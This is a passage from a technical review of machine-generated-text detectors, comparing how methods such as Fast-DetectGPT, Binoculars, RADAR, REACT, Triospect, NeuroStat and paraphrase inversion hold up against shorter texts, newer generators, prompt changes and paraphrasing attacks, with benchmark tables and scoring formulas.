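The difficult generators were mostly older base models, but Lastde did worst on sampled text from GPT-4, a chat model. So limiting a test to chat models would not remove the problem for every detector.

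### Short texts

Length can shift a detector's scores too. Shill and Nandi cut a fifth of their documents to 50, 100 and 200 words, and kept the thresholds set on full-length human texts. At 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while it still flagged only 1% of human texts. Binoculars stayed stable at every length.

A possible reason, which Shill and Nandi did not test, is that the two detectors' formulas depend differently on text length. Fast-DetectGPT divides a total by its standard deviation. The total grows in proportion to the number of tokens $L$, but the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{L}$, so the score of a typical machine text grows with $\sqrt{L}$. In the earlier toy passage, a writer who picked the most likely token 65% of the time scored 3.0 over 100 positions, but would score only 1.5 over 25. Human texts average around 0 at any length, so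 they stay below the threshold. Binoculars divides one average by another, and its expected value doesn't depend on length in this way.

RADAR scored short texts as more machine-like, whoever wrote them. Its detection rate rose from 24% to 74% on short texts, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. If people wrote half of a set of short answers, about 45% of the answers RADAR flagged would be theirs.

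### Newer models and heavier rewriting

The MOSAIC benchmark from Li and colleagues combines edits with newer generators. For each of 16,000 human texts, one of six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a new version following one of 36 attack prompts. The attacks fall into eight categories, including swapping synonyms, mixing human and machine sentences, translating through several languages, and adopting a persona.

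MIRAGE provides some results without an attack. The table gives AUROC on its fully generated texts and on MOSAIC as a whole.

| Detector | MIRAGE, generated | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.494 | 0.461 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.777 | 0.464 |
| Binoculars | – | 0.486 |
| ImBD (trained scoring model) | 0.860 | 0.717 |
| DetectAnyLLM (trained scoring model) | 0.953 | 0.771 |

The untrained detectors were near or below chance on MOSAIC. Log-likelihood was already at about chance on MIRAGE's unattacked texts, so the attacks can't be the main reason for its poor result. Fast-DetectGPT was above chance on those texts but lost nearly all of that advantage on MOSAIC. Most of MOSAIC's human texts probably come from MIRAGE, which supplied 89% of the raw collection, so this drop mainly reflects the change in machine texts.

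MOSAIC has no unattacked texts from its six models, so it is unclear how much of that fall came from the attacks and how much from the new generators. Li and colleagues also ran every untrained detector with Qwen2-0.5B, a scoring model with about a fourteenth as many parameters as the Falcon models that Binoculars uses by default. A larger scoring model might have done better on both benchmarks.

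Li and colleagues' RoBERTa results don't show how well a trained neural detector would do. They say they retrained all the trained baselines on the same 500 pairs, but their two RoBERTa models averaged 0.510 and 0.515 on MIRAGE, the same averages that Shen and colleagues report for OpenAI's 2019 detectors with no retraining. When Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 500 pairs, the two sizes averaged 0.934 and 0.963.

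MOSAIC allows one comparison of attacks with generators, for Li and colleagues' own detector, NeuroStat. Its AUROC ranged only from 0.796 to 0.865 across the six generators, but from 0.712 to 0.989 across the eight attack categories. On RAID, generators usually mattered more than attacks. The likely reason for the difference is that MOSAIC's generators are all recent chat models, five of them run with default settings, while RAID includes base models and two very different ways of picking words.

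### Changing only the instructions

Even with the same model and topic, changing the prompt can change the kind of text produced. Kirichenko had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, write Russian texts for 45 tasks, and compared a neutral brief with a strict editorial one. Four procedures scored how machine-like the texts were. The strict brief lowered the scores from an index of counted features, a classifier trained on the same features, and a measure of average log-probability, but it raised the score from a language model judge. The confidence intervals for all four changes excluded zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in direction.

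The same study shows how a benchmark can make a detector look better than it is. Kirichenko's human texts came from archives published before 2022, and the machine texts came from model interfaces. A classifier given only a label for each text's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0000. Real detectors don't get this label, but they can pick up traces of the source, such as formatting or subject. They would keep this advantage after light edits to the test texts, but lose it if the human writing came from a different source.

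The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar comparison in English with three commercial detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all written before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author on a shared topic, one imitating the author's style after seeing five of the author's passages and one from only a short, plain prompt.

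| Detector | Human flagged | Plain prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Imitated fiction, missed | Imitated science, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 5% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly every plainly prompted passage but missed roughly a quarter of the imitated scientific ones. Nobody had reworded these texts, so a test of robustness to edits would not have covered this weakness. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower the overall miss rates on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

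Pangram and GPTZero missed almost the same number of imitations, 30 and 32 out of 297, although they belong to different families. Pangram's maker describes it as a neural classifier that doesn't use perplexity, while GPTZero's maker says it relies on perplexity and how much it varies. Genre made a much larger difference than family. Originality.ai missed few fiction imitations and many scientific ones, but it also flagged 10% of human fiction and only 1% of human science. This would happen if it generally scored fiction as more machine-like than science, whoever wrote it.

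Pangram, a commercial detector, has done well against both edits and shift. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram's error rates were near zero across several genres and four generators, and stayed low on passages of 50 words or fewer and on texts from a humanising tool. In the same study, according to Kirichenko, open-source detection wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Pangram's maker says it repeatedly retrains the detector on difficult human texts, which should help with unfamiliar writers. Neither study can show whether this retraining explains the results, and Epoch AI's imitations show that the robustness has limits.

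### Do the same detectors do well on both?

Shill and Nandi measured how the same nine detectors respond to edits and to different generators, which allows a rough comparison. The table ranks the detectors from most stable (1) to least stable (9). The generator ranking is based on the gap between the best and worst combinations. One edit ranking is based on the largest loss of one-sided AUROC, and the other on the largest loss of two-sided AUROC.

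| Detector | Generators | Edits, one-sided | Edits, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR (neural) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Binoculars | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Lastde | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Log-rank | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Whether detectors that are more robust to edits also seem more robust to new generators depends on the evaluation. The rank correlation between the two kinds of robustness is 0.33 with one-sided losses and about −0.58 with two-sided losses, where 1 would mean identical orders and −1 opposite ones. RADAR accounts for much of the change, because its weakness to look-alike letters and invisible characters shows up in its two-sided AUROC but not its one-sided one.

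Neither correlation is strong evidence. With nine detectors, an observed correlation of 0.33 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. That range is too narrow because the detectors are not independent. Three are versions of Fast-DetectGPT, and four use GPT-Neo as the scoring model. The sample also includes only two neural detectors and none that relies on counted features.

A better test would cross the two changes. Researchers would take human texts from several sources in each genre, have each generator write on the same topics, and apply each edit to both the human and the machine texts. They would set thresholds once, on clean human texts from a home population $A$, and then measure detection in $A$ and in a new population $B$. If $T_{A}$ and $T_{B}$ are the detection rates on clean texts, and $T_{A}'$ and $T_{B}'$ the rates after an edit, three quantities matter:

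$$\text{edit loss}=T_{A}-T_{A}'\qquad \text{shift loss}=T_{A}-T_{B}$$

$$\text{interaction}=(T_{B}-T_{B}')-(T_{A}-T_{A}')$$

The interaction shows whether an edit lowers detection by the same amount in the new population as in the original one. There is reason to doubt that it does, since DIPPER lowered Binoculars' detection rate on RAID but raised it on DetectRL. The researchers would also need the same three figures for false positives, because RADAR's results on short texts show that a detection rate can rise without the detector getting better at telling machine text from human text.

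RAID already combines many kinds of writing, generators and edits, so much of the material exists. It lacks recent models, and researchers would have to retrain the neural detectors with some kinds of writing held out, as Shen and colleagues did with MAGE. They would also need many more detectors. By a standard approximation, the number required to detect a true correlation $r$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

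$$n\approx 3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

This gives about 29 independent detectors if the true correlation is 0.5, and nearly 70 if it is 0.33.

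## Can detectors be made more robust?

Several methods make detectors more robust to rewording, at least as measured by AUROC, but there is much less evidence that they do so without flagging more human writers. Cleaning a text before scoring it easily undoes most character changes, but it can't restore replaced words. Researchers have therefore tried training detectors on rewritten text, changing the scoring formula, combining several signals, and reversing the rewriting. A convincing test would cover both human and machine text, use a low false-positive rate, and include attacks and generators not used to develop the method. Few published tests do all of this.

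### Training against an attacker

*Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2024) describes how RADAR makes a detector more robust by training it against a paraphraser. The paraphraser learns to rewrite machine texts so that the detector classifies them as human-written, while the detector learns to recognise the rewritten texts. As the detector improves, the paraphraser has to find new wordings, so the detector trains on harder examples than a fixed collection would supply.

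The training seems to work in one-sided tests, but a detector trained this way may learn to flag rewriting in general. That would explain why, under back-translation, its AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 in Shill and Nandi's one-sided test but fell close to chance in the two-sided one.

GREATER, from *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), also trains a detector against an attack program, but this program substitutes words. The paper compares the detector with others, including RADAR, on 16 kinds of edit and attack.

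Both methods need a fair amount of labelled data. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, retrained RADAR and GREATER on small samples from four datasets and compared them with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, Binoculars and their own method, REACT. The table shows accuracy on unedited text, averaged over the four datasets, for the smallest and largest training samples.

| Detector | 32-shot training | 256-shot training |
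|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| RADAR | 76.8% | 91.0% |
| GREATER | 71.7% | 96.0% |
| REACT | 90.9% | 96.4% |

At the smallest size, training against an attacker made RADAR and GREATER less accurate than ordinary RoBERTa. RADAR's results also depended heavily on which examples it received. On RAID, its accuracy at the largest size had a standard deviation of 23.5 percentage points across three random samples.

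In REACT, a language model rewrites every training text to sound more human, and the detector trains on the original $x$ and the rewrite $\tilde x$ together. If $y$ is the original's label, the main part of the loss is:

$$\text{loss}=-\log P(y\mid x)-\alpha\log P(\text{machine}\mid\tilde x)$$

The second term of the loss labels every rewrite as machine-written, including rewrites of human texts. With equal numbers of human and machine originals, this gives three machine labels for every human one, and the weight $\alpha$ limits the imbalance. Another part of the loss pushes the internal vector of a human text away from that of its rewrite.

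Across four types of attack, including DIPPER and back-translation, an average of 10.0% of attacks on the REACT detector succeeded, 3.7 percentage points below the best rival in each setting. After training on a small RAID sample, RADAR and GREATER fell close to chance when text was rewritten to seem more human, while REACT fell much less. REACT needs extra computation during training, but the finished detector runs as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

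These success rates cover only machine texts, so they don't show how many edited human texts REACT would flag. Its training suggests that the number would be high, because its labels classify a human-written essay polished by a language model as machine-generated. A school that allows such polishing would consider that result a false accusation.

### A formula for heavy tails

*T-Detect* changes the formula instead of the training. It keeps Fast-DetectGPT's expected log-probability $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$, but replaces the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme values:

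$$T(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-2)}}$$

Lower values of the parameter $\nu$ give heavier tails. At the default of 5, the square root is about 1.29 for every text. Dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't change AUROC or the detection rate at 1% FPR. In the paper's sensitivity test, AUROC stayed at 0.807 as $\nu$ went from 3 to 7.

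Yet *T-Detect* had an AUROC of 0.798 on RAID, compared with 0.792 for Fast-DetectGPT. This may be because the program used the formula in the paper's appendix, which divides by the variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ instead of the standard deviation. The variance grows in proportion to a text's length, as the numerator does, so the score would no longer rise with length. Binoculars' score doesn't rise with length either, and *T-Detect* came within 0.007 of its AUROC in all eight of RAID's domains. If the program did use the appendix's formula, the small gain probably came from correcting for length, not from the heavier tails.

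The new formula requires no extra computation, but there is little reason to prefer it because Binoculars scored 0.800 overall on the same texts. An AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work, including the experiments, and its human supervisors advise readers to evaluate the findings critically. Wang and colleagues had earlier dealt with extreme values more directly by leaving out the least probable tokens, which recovered much more of the lost AUROC.

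### Scoring several versions of a text

Triospect, from Bao and colleagues, has an existing detector score two rewritten versions of each text as well as the original. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes both versions. The first simplifies the text but keeps its meaning, and the second keeps the style but replaces the subject matter. In one example, Jane finds a lost puppy in a park and returns it to its owner. The first version tells this story in one plain sentence, and the second has Alex find a kitten in a garden. Humanising tools change wording more than content, so the simplified version should get a similar score whether or not someone has used such a tool.

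The detector scores the original and both new versions, which gives each text three numbers. From labelled examples, Triospect fits one three-dimensional normal distribution to the human texts and another to the machine texts. If $\rho_H$ and $\rho_M$ are their densities at the point $s$ given by a new text's three scores, then:

$$P(\text{machine}\mid s)=\frac{\rho_M(s)}{\lambda\,\rho_H(s)+\rho_M(s)}$$

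Here $\lambda$ is the number of human texts per machine text. If the scores are four times as likely under the machine distribution as under the human one, the probability that the text is machine-generated is 0.8 when human and machine texts are equally common, but only 0.31 when nine texts in ten are human. Twenty pairs of labelled texts were enough to fit the distributions.

The table shows results on the humanised texts in Humanize-16K, with each detector used alone and then inside Triospect.

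| Detector | AUROC, alone | AUROC, Triospect | Caught at 1% FPR, alone | Caught at 1% FPR, Triospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.627 | 0.850 | 31% | 44% |
| Binoculars | 0.629 | 0.848 | 30% | 35% |
| ImBD | 0.821 | 0.879 | 34% | 41% |

Triospect raised Binoculars' AUROC by 0.219 but raised its detection rate at the strict threshold by only five percentage points. Most of the AUROC gain came from machine texts whose scores rose above those of typical human writing but didn't reach the threshold. Triospect did better on RAID's attacks, where it raised Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% FPR from 39% to 61%.

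The rewriting detector takes about 2.1 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 for Fast-DetectGPT alone. Limiting each new version to 25 tokens cuts this to 0.5 seconds, but detection on RAID falls to 42% and most of the gain is lost. Raidar, an older rewriting detector, had a higher AUROC on the humanised texts (0.911), but it took 19.5 seconds per text and caught only 17% of RAID's machine texts at the strict threshold.

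Triospect did not help against synonym swaps. Binoculars alone made 108 errors on these texts, all of them missed machine texts. With Triospect, it missed 99 machine texts but also flagged 19 human ones, for 118 errors. Synonym swaps leave the sentence patterns and most of the meaning intact, so the three scores tend to agree and the extra two add little information.

Triospect performed almost as well on unfamiliar topics and generators. Leaving the test topic out of the calibration texts lowered AUROC by only 0.004 on average, and leaving out the generator made almost no difference. But the calibration texts included the same kinds of attack as the test, so these results don't show how Triospect handles a new kind. The test on Humanize-16K was also one-sided.

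### Paraphrasing before scoring

Shill and Nandi tried a simpler use of rewriting, in which the detector scores paraphrases of a text instead of the text itself. They reasoned that an evader controls the submitted text but not how a paraphraser will reword it. They had a model write five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine documents from RAID.

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 on the original documents to 0.81 on the paraphrases. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. When the machine texts had already gone through a paraphrasing attack, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.77. The paraphraser had replaced much of the wording that distinguished the two classes.

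This seems to conflict with Triospect's results, but the two methods use rewriting differently. Triospect adds new scores to the original one, whereas Shill and Nandi discarded the original score. Their detector also worked well before they changed it. Fast-DetectGPT alone reaches an AUROC of only 0.627 on humanised text, so even a score with an AUROC of about 0.8 would be useful there.

### Combining statistical and neural signals

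Another approach combines statistical and neural evidence in one detector. This doesn't guarantee robustness. In an early test by Crothers and colleagues, word replacement reversed more of the combined detector's classifications than the statistical detector's. OSTAR, from Yao and colleagues, adds statistical features to a fine-tuned classifier and trains it by contrasting each text's features before and after an attack. In their tests, it outperformed existing detectors on three datasets under various attacks.

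NeuroStat, from Li and colleagues, combines the signals more closely. It passes the text once through a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, and keeps both the log-probability of every token and the model's internal vectors. A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence of log-probabilities to pick up local changes, such as a sudden drop in predictability where a human sentence follows a machine one. NeuroStat then scales the filter outputs $c$:

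$$\tilde c=c\times\big(1+\sigma(Wu)\big)$$

The vector $u$ holds the text's average entropy and average log-rank, $W$ is a set of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each multiplier therefore lies between 1 and 2, so the overall statistics can strengthen a local signal but cannot erase it. In practice, the multipliers tended to be larger when average entropy was low.

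A second branch averages the internal vectors, giving more weight to the most informative tokens. A final classifier uses the outputs of both branches. During training, a penalty discourages the two branches from producing similar outputs, which lowered the average squared cosine similarity between them from 0.358 to 0.018.

On MOSAIC, NeuroStat reached an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.771 for the best rival, DetectAnyLLM. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 57.7% of machine texts, compared with DetectAnyLLM's 40.5%. It took about 10% more time and memory per text. Li and colleagues trained it on 500 pairs of human texts and machine-polished versions, with none of MOSAIC's 36 attacks, so these results measure its performance on unseen attacks.

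The size of the gain depends on which language model the detector uses. With the larger Qwen3.5-0.8B, NeuroStat's AUROC was only 0.781, and it did worse than DetectAnyLLM on four of the eight attack categories, including paraphrasing and synonyms. Its detection rate at a 5% false positive rate stayed high, at 58.1%.

### Does fooling one signal expose an edit to the other?

Li and colleagues argue that NeuroStat is robust because changing the style creates odd probabilities that the statistical branch detects, while manipulating the probabilities damages the coherence that the neural branch measures. Their tests of partial versions of the detector allow a rough check of this explanation. The table gives AUROC for each branch alone, for the two joined without the scaling step, and for the full detector.

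| Attack category | Neural only | Statistical only | Joined | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed human and machine text | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.769 |
| Synonym swaps | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
| Repeated translation | 0.710 | 0.640 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Paraphrasing and polishing | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.715 | 0.773 |
| Personas and special prompts | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.841 | 0.899 |
| Character changes | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
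| Repeated rewriting | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.902 | 0.955 |
| Specialised formats | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.989 |

The same attacks tended to be hard for both branches. If the argument were right in its strong form, attacks that defeated one branch would be easy for the other. The two branches' AUROCs have a correlation of 0.88 across the eight categories and differ by at most 0.07 in any category. Character changes gave both branches their worst or nearly their worst result.

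The statistical branch did better on synonyms and the neural branch did better on translation, so each supplies some evidence that the other lacks. But joining them raised AUROC by only about 0.018 on average over the better branch in each category. The scaling step added another 0.046, so how the detector combines the signals mattered more than having both. Category averages also can't show whether the same texts fooled both branches.

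None of these attacks used NeuroStat's score as feedback. An evader who could see the combined score could work against all the branches at once, and the results give little evidence of how NeuroStat would perform in that case. MOSAIC also has the same labelling problem as REACT. Every machine text in it is a rewritten human text, some only lightly polished, so the detector is scored as correct when it flags people who used a model as an editor.

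### Reversing the paraphrase

Rivera Soto and colleagues made the opposite choice, labelling a paraphrased human text as human. Their defence tries to restore a paraphrased text to something like its original.

One defense against paraphrasing uses a version of Mistral-7B trained to turn paraphrases back into their source texts. Its training data paired existing texts with paraphrases generated by language models. A classifier first checks whether a submitted text looks paraphrased. If it does, the trained model generates 100 possible originals, and the program keeps the one whose style differs most from the submitted text. Any existing detector can then score the result.

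The test set contained equal numbers of human texts, paraphrased human texts and paraphrased machine texts. The table gives AUROC before and after inversion for three of the seven detectors tested.

| Detector | Reddit comments | arXiv abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| Binoculars | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| RADAR | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.95 |

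Rivera Soto and colleagues report an overall gain of 22%, which is the average of the relative increases. These were largest for detectors that started near or below chance. In absolute terms, the average AUROC rose from 0.70 to about 0.82, which is still a large improvement. The test is also fairer than most because it includes paraphrased human texts.

Inverting a paraphrase doesn't recover the exact original wording. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 1, paraphrases of machine texts scored 0.17 against their originals, and a typical inversion scored 0.35. For human texts, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. Machine text is easier to restore because its wording is more predictable, and this difference may help the detector tell it from human text.

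The weakest step is deciding which texts to invert. The classifier that makes this decision had an F1 of 0.94 on Reddit but only 0.67 on arXiv abstracts. A method that takes less compute, based on how much the inversion model changed a text, had an F1 of 0.52 on the abstracts. Using it on them lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86.

A system trained on film reviews also improved detection on abstracts, and one trained on abstracts improved detection on film reviews. The inversion model could partly restore paraphrases by GPT-4, which it had not trained on, but that test measured how well it recovered the wording, not how well it improved detection. The results include no detection rate at a low false-positive rate. Generating 100 versions with a seven-billion-parameter model also takes a lot of computing for a school or platform that checks many texts.

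### Looking up past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed detection by retrieval in 2023, in the paper that introduced DIPPER. A company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes. To check a text, a program searches the store for an output with a similar embedding, without judging the text's style. Paraphrasing keeps most of the meaning, so a paraphrased output should still match the stored original.

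Retrieval needs the company's cooperation and a searchable record of its users' outputs, which raises privacy concerns. Rivera Soto and colleagues object that a checker would need access to all of a model's generations. Retrieval can't cover models that people run on their own computers, because no company has a record of those outputs. A match also can't show who had the ideas, since the record would include an essay that a student wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish.

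False matches also become more likely as the store grows. If an unrelated human text has a probability $q$ of matching any one stored output, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ outputs is:

$$1-(1-q)^N\approx 1-e^{-qN}$$

If $q$ is one in a billion, the false-positive rate is about 1% with ten million stored outputs and 63% with a billion. As the store grew, the company would have to require closer matches, so it would miss more of the heavily paraphrased texts.

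### Recognising a model's writing style

A paraphrase can change the probabilities a language model assigns to a text while leaving much of the text's style in place. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* tests StyleDetect, a detector that relies on the remaining style. StyleDetect uses a network trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author, whatever their topic, and compares a new text's vector with those of 100 sample texts from the suspected generator.

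StyleDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on Reddit comments across two unattacked sets and seven attacked ones, compared with 0.70 for Binoculars and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the machine texts, StyleDetect scored 0.99 and Binoculars 0.68. DIPPER lowered StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.89, still above Binoculars' 0.83.

The 100 samples give StyleDetect an advantage, because the other two detectors had no examples from the generator. But a similar detector that compares meaning instead of style averaged only 0.73 with the same samples, so most of the benefit came from the style vectors.

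StyleDetect's samples came from the generator before any attack, so they included no attacked texts. But the method requires knowing which generator to sample, and a teacher or platform often won't know this. The comparison was also one-sided and used the full AUROC. A rewriting system trained both to avoid detection and to imitate particular people's styles can defeat StyleDetect on a single document, although detection recovers when several documents from the same source are available.
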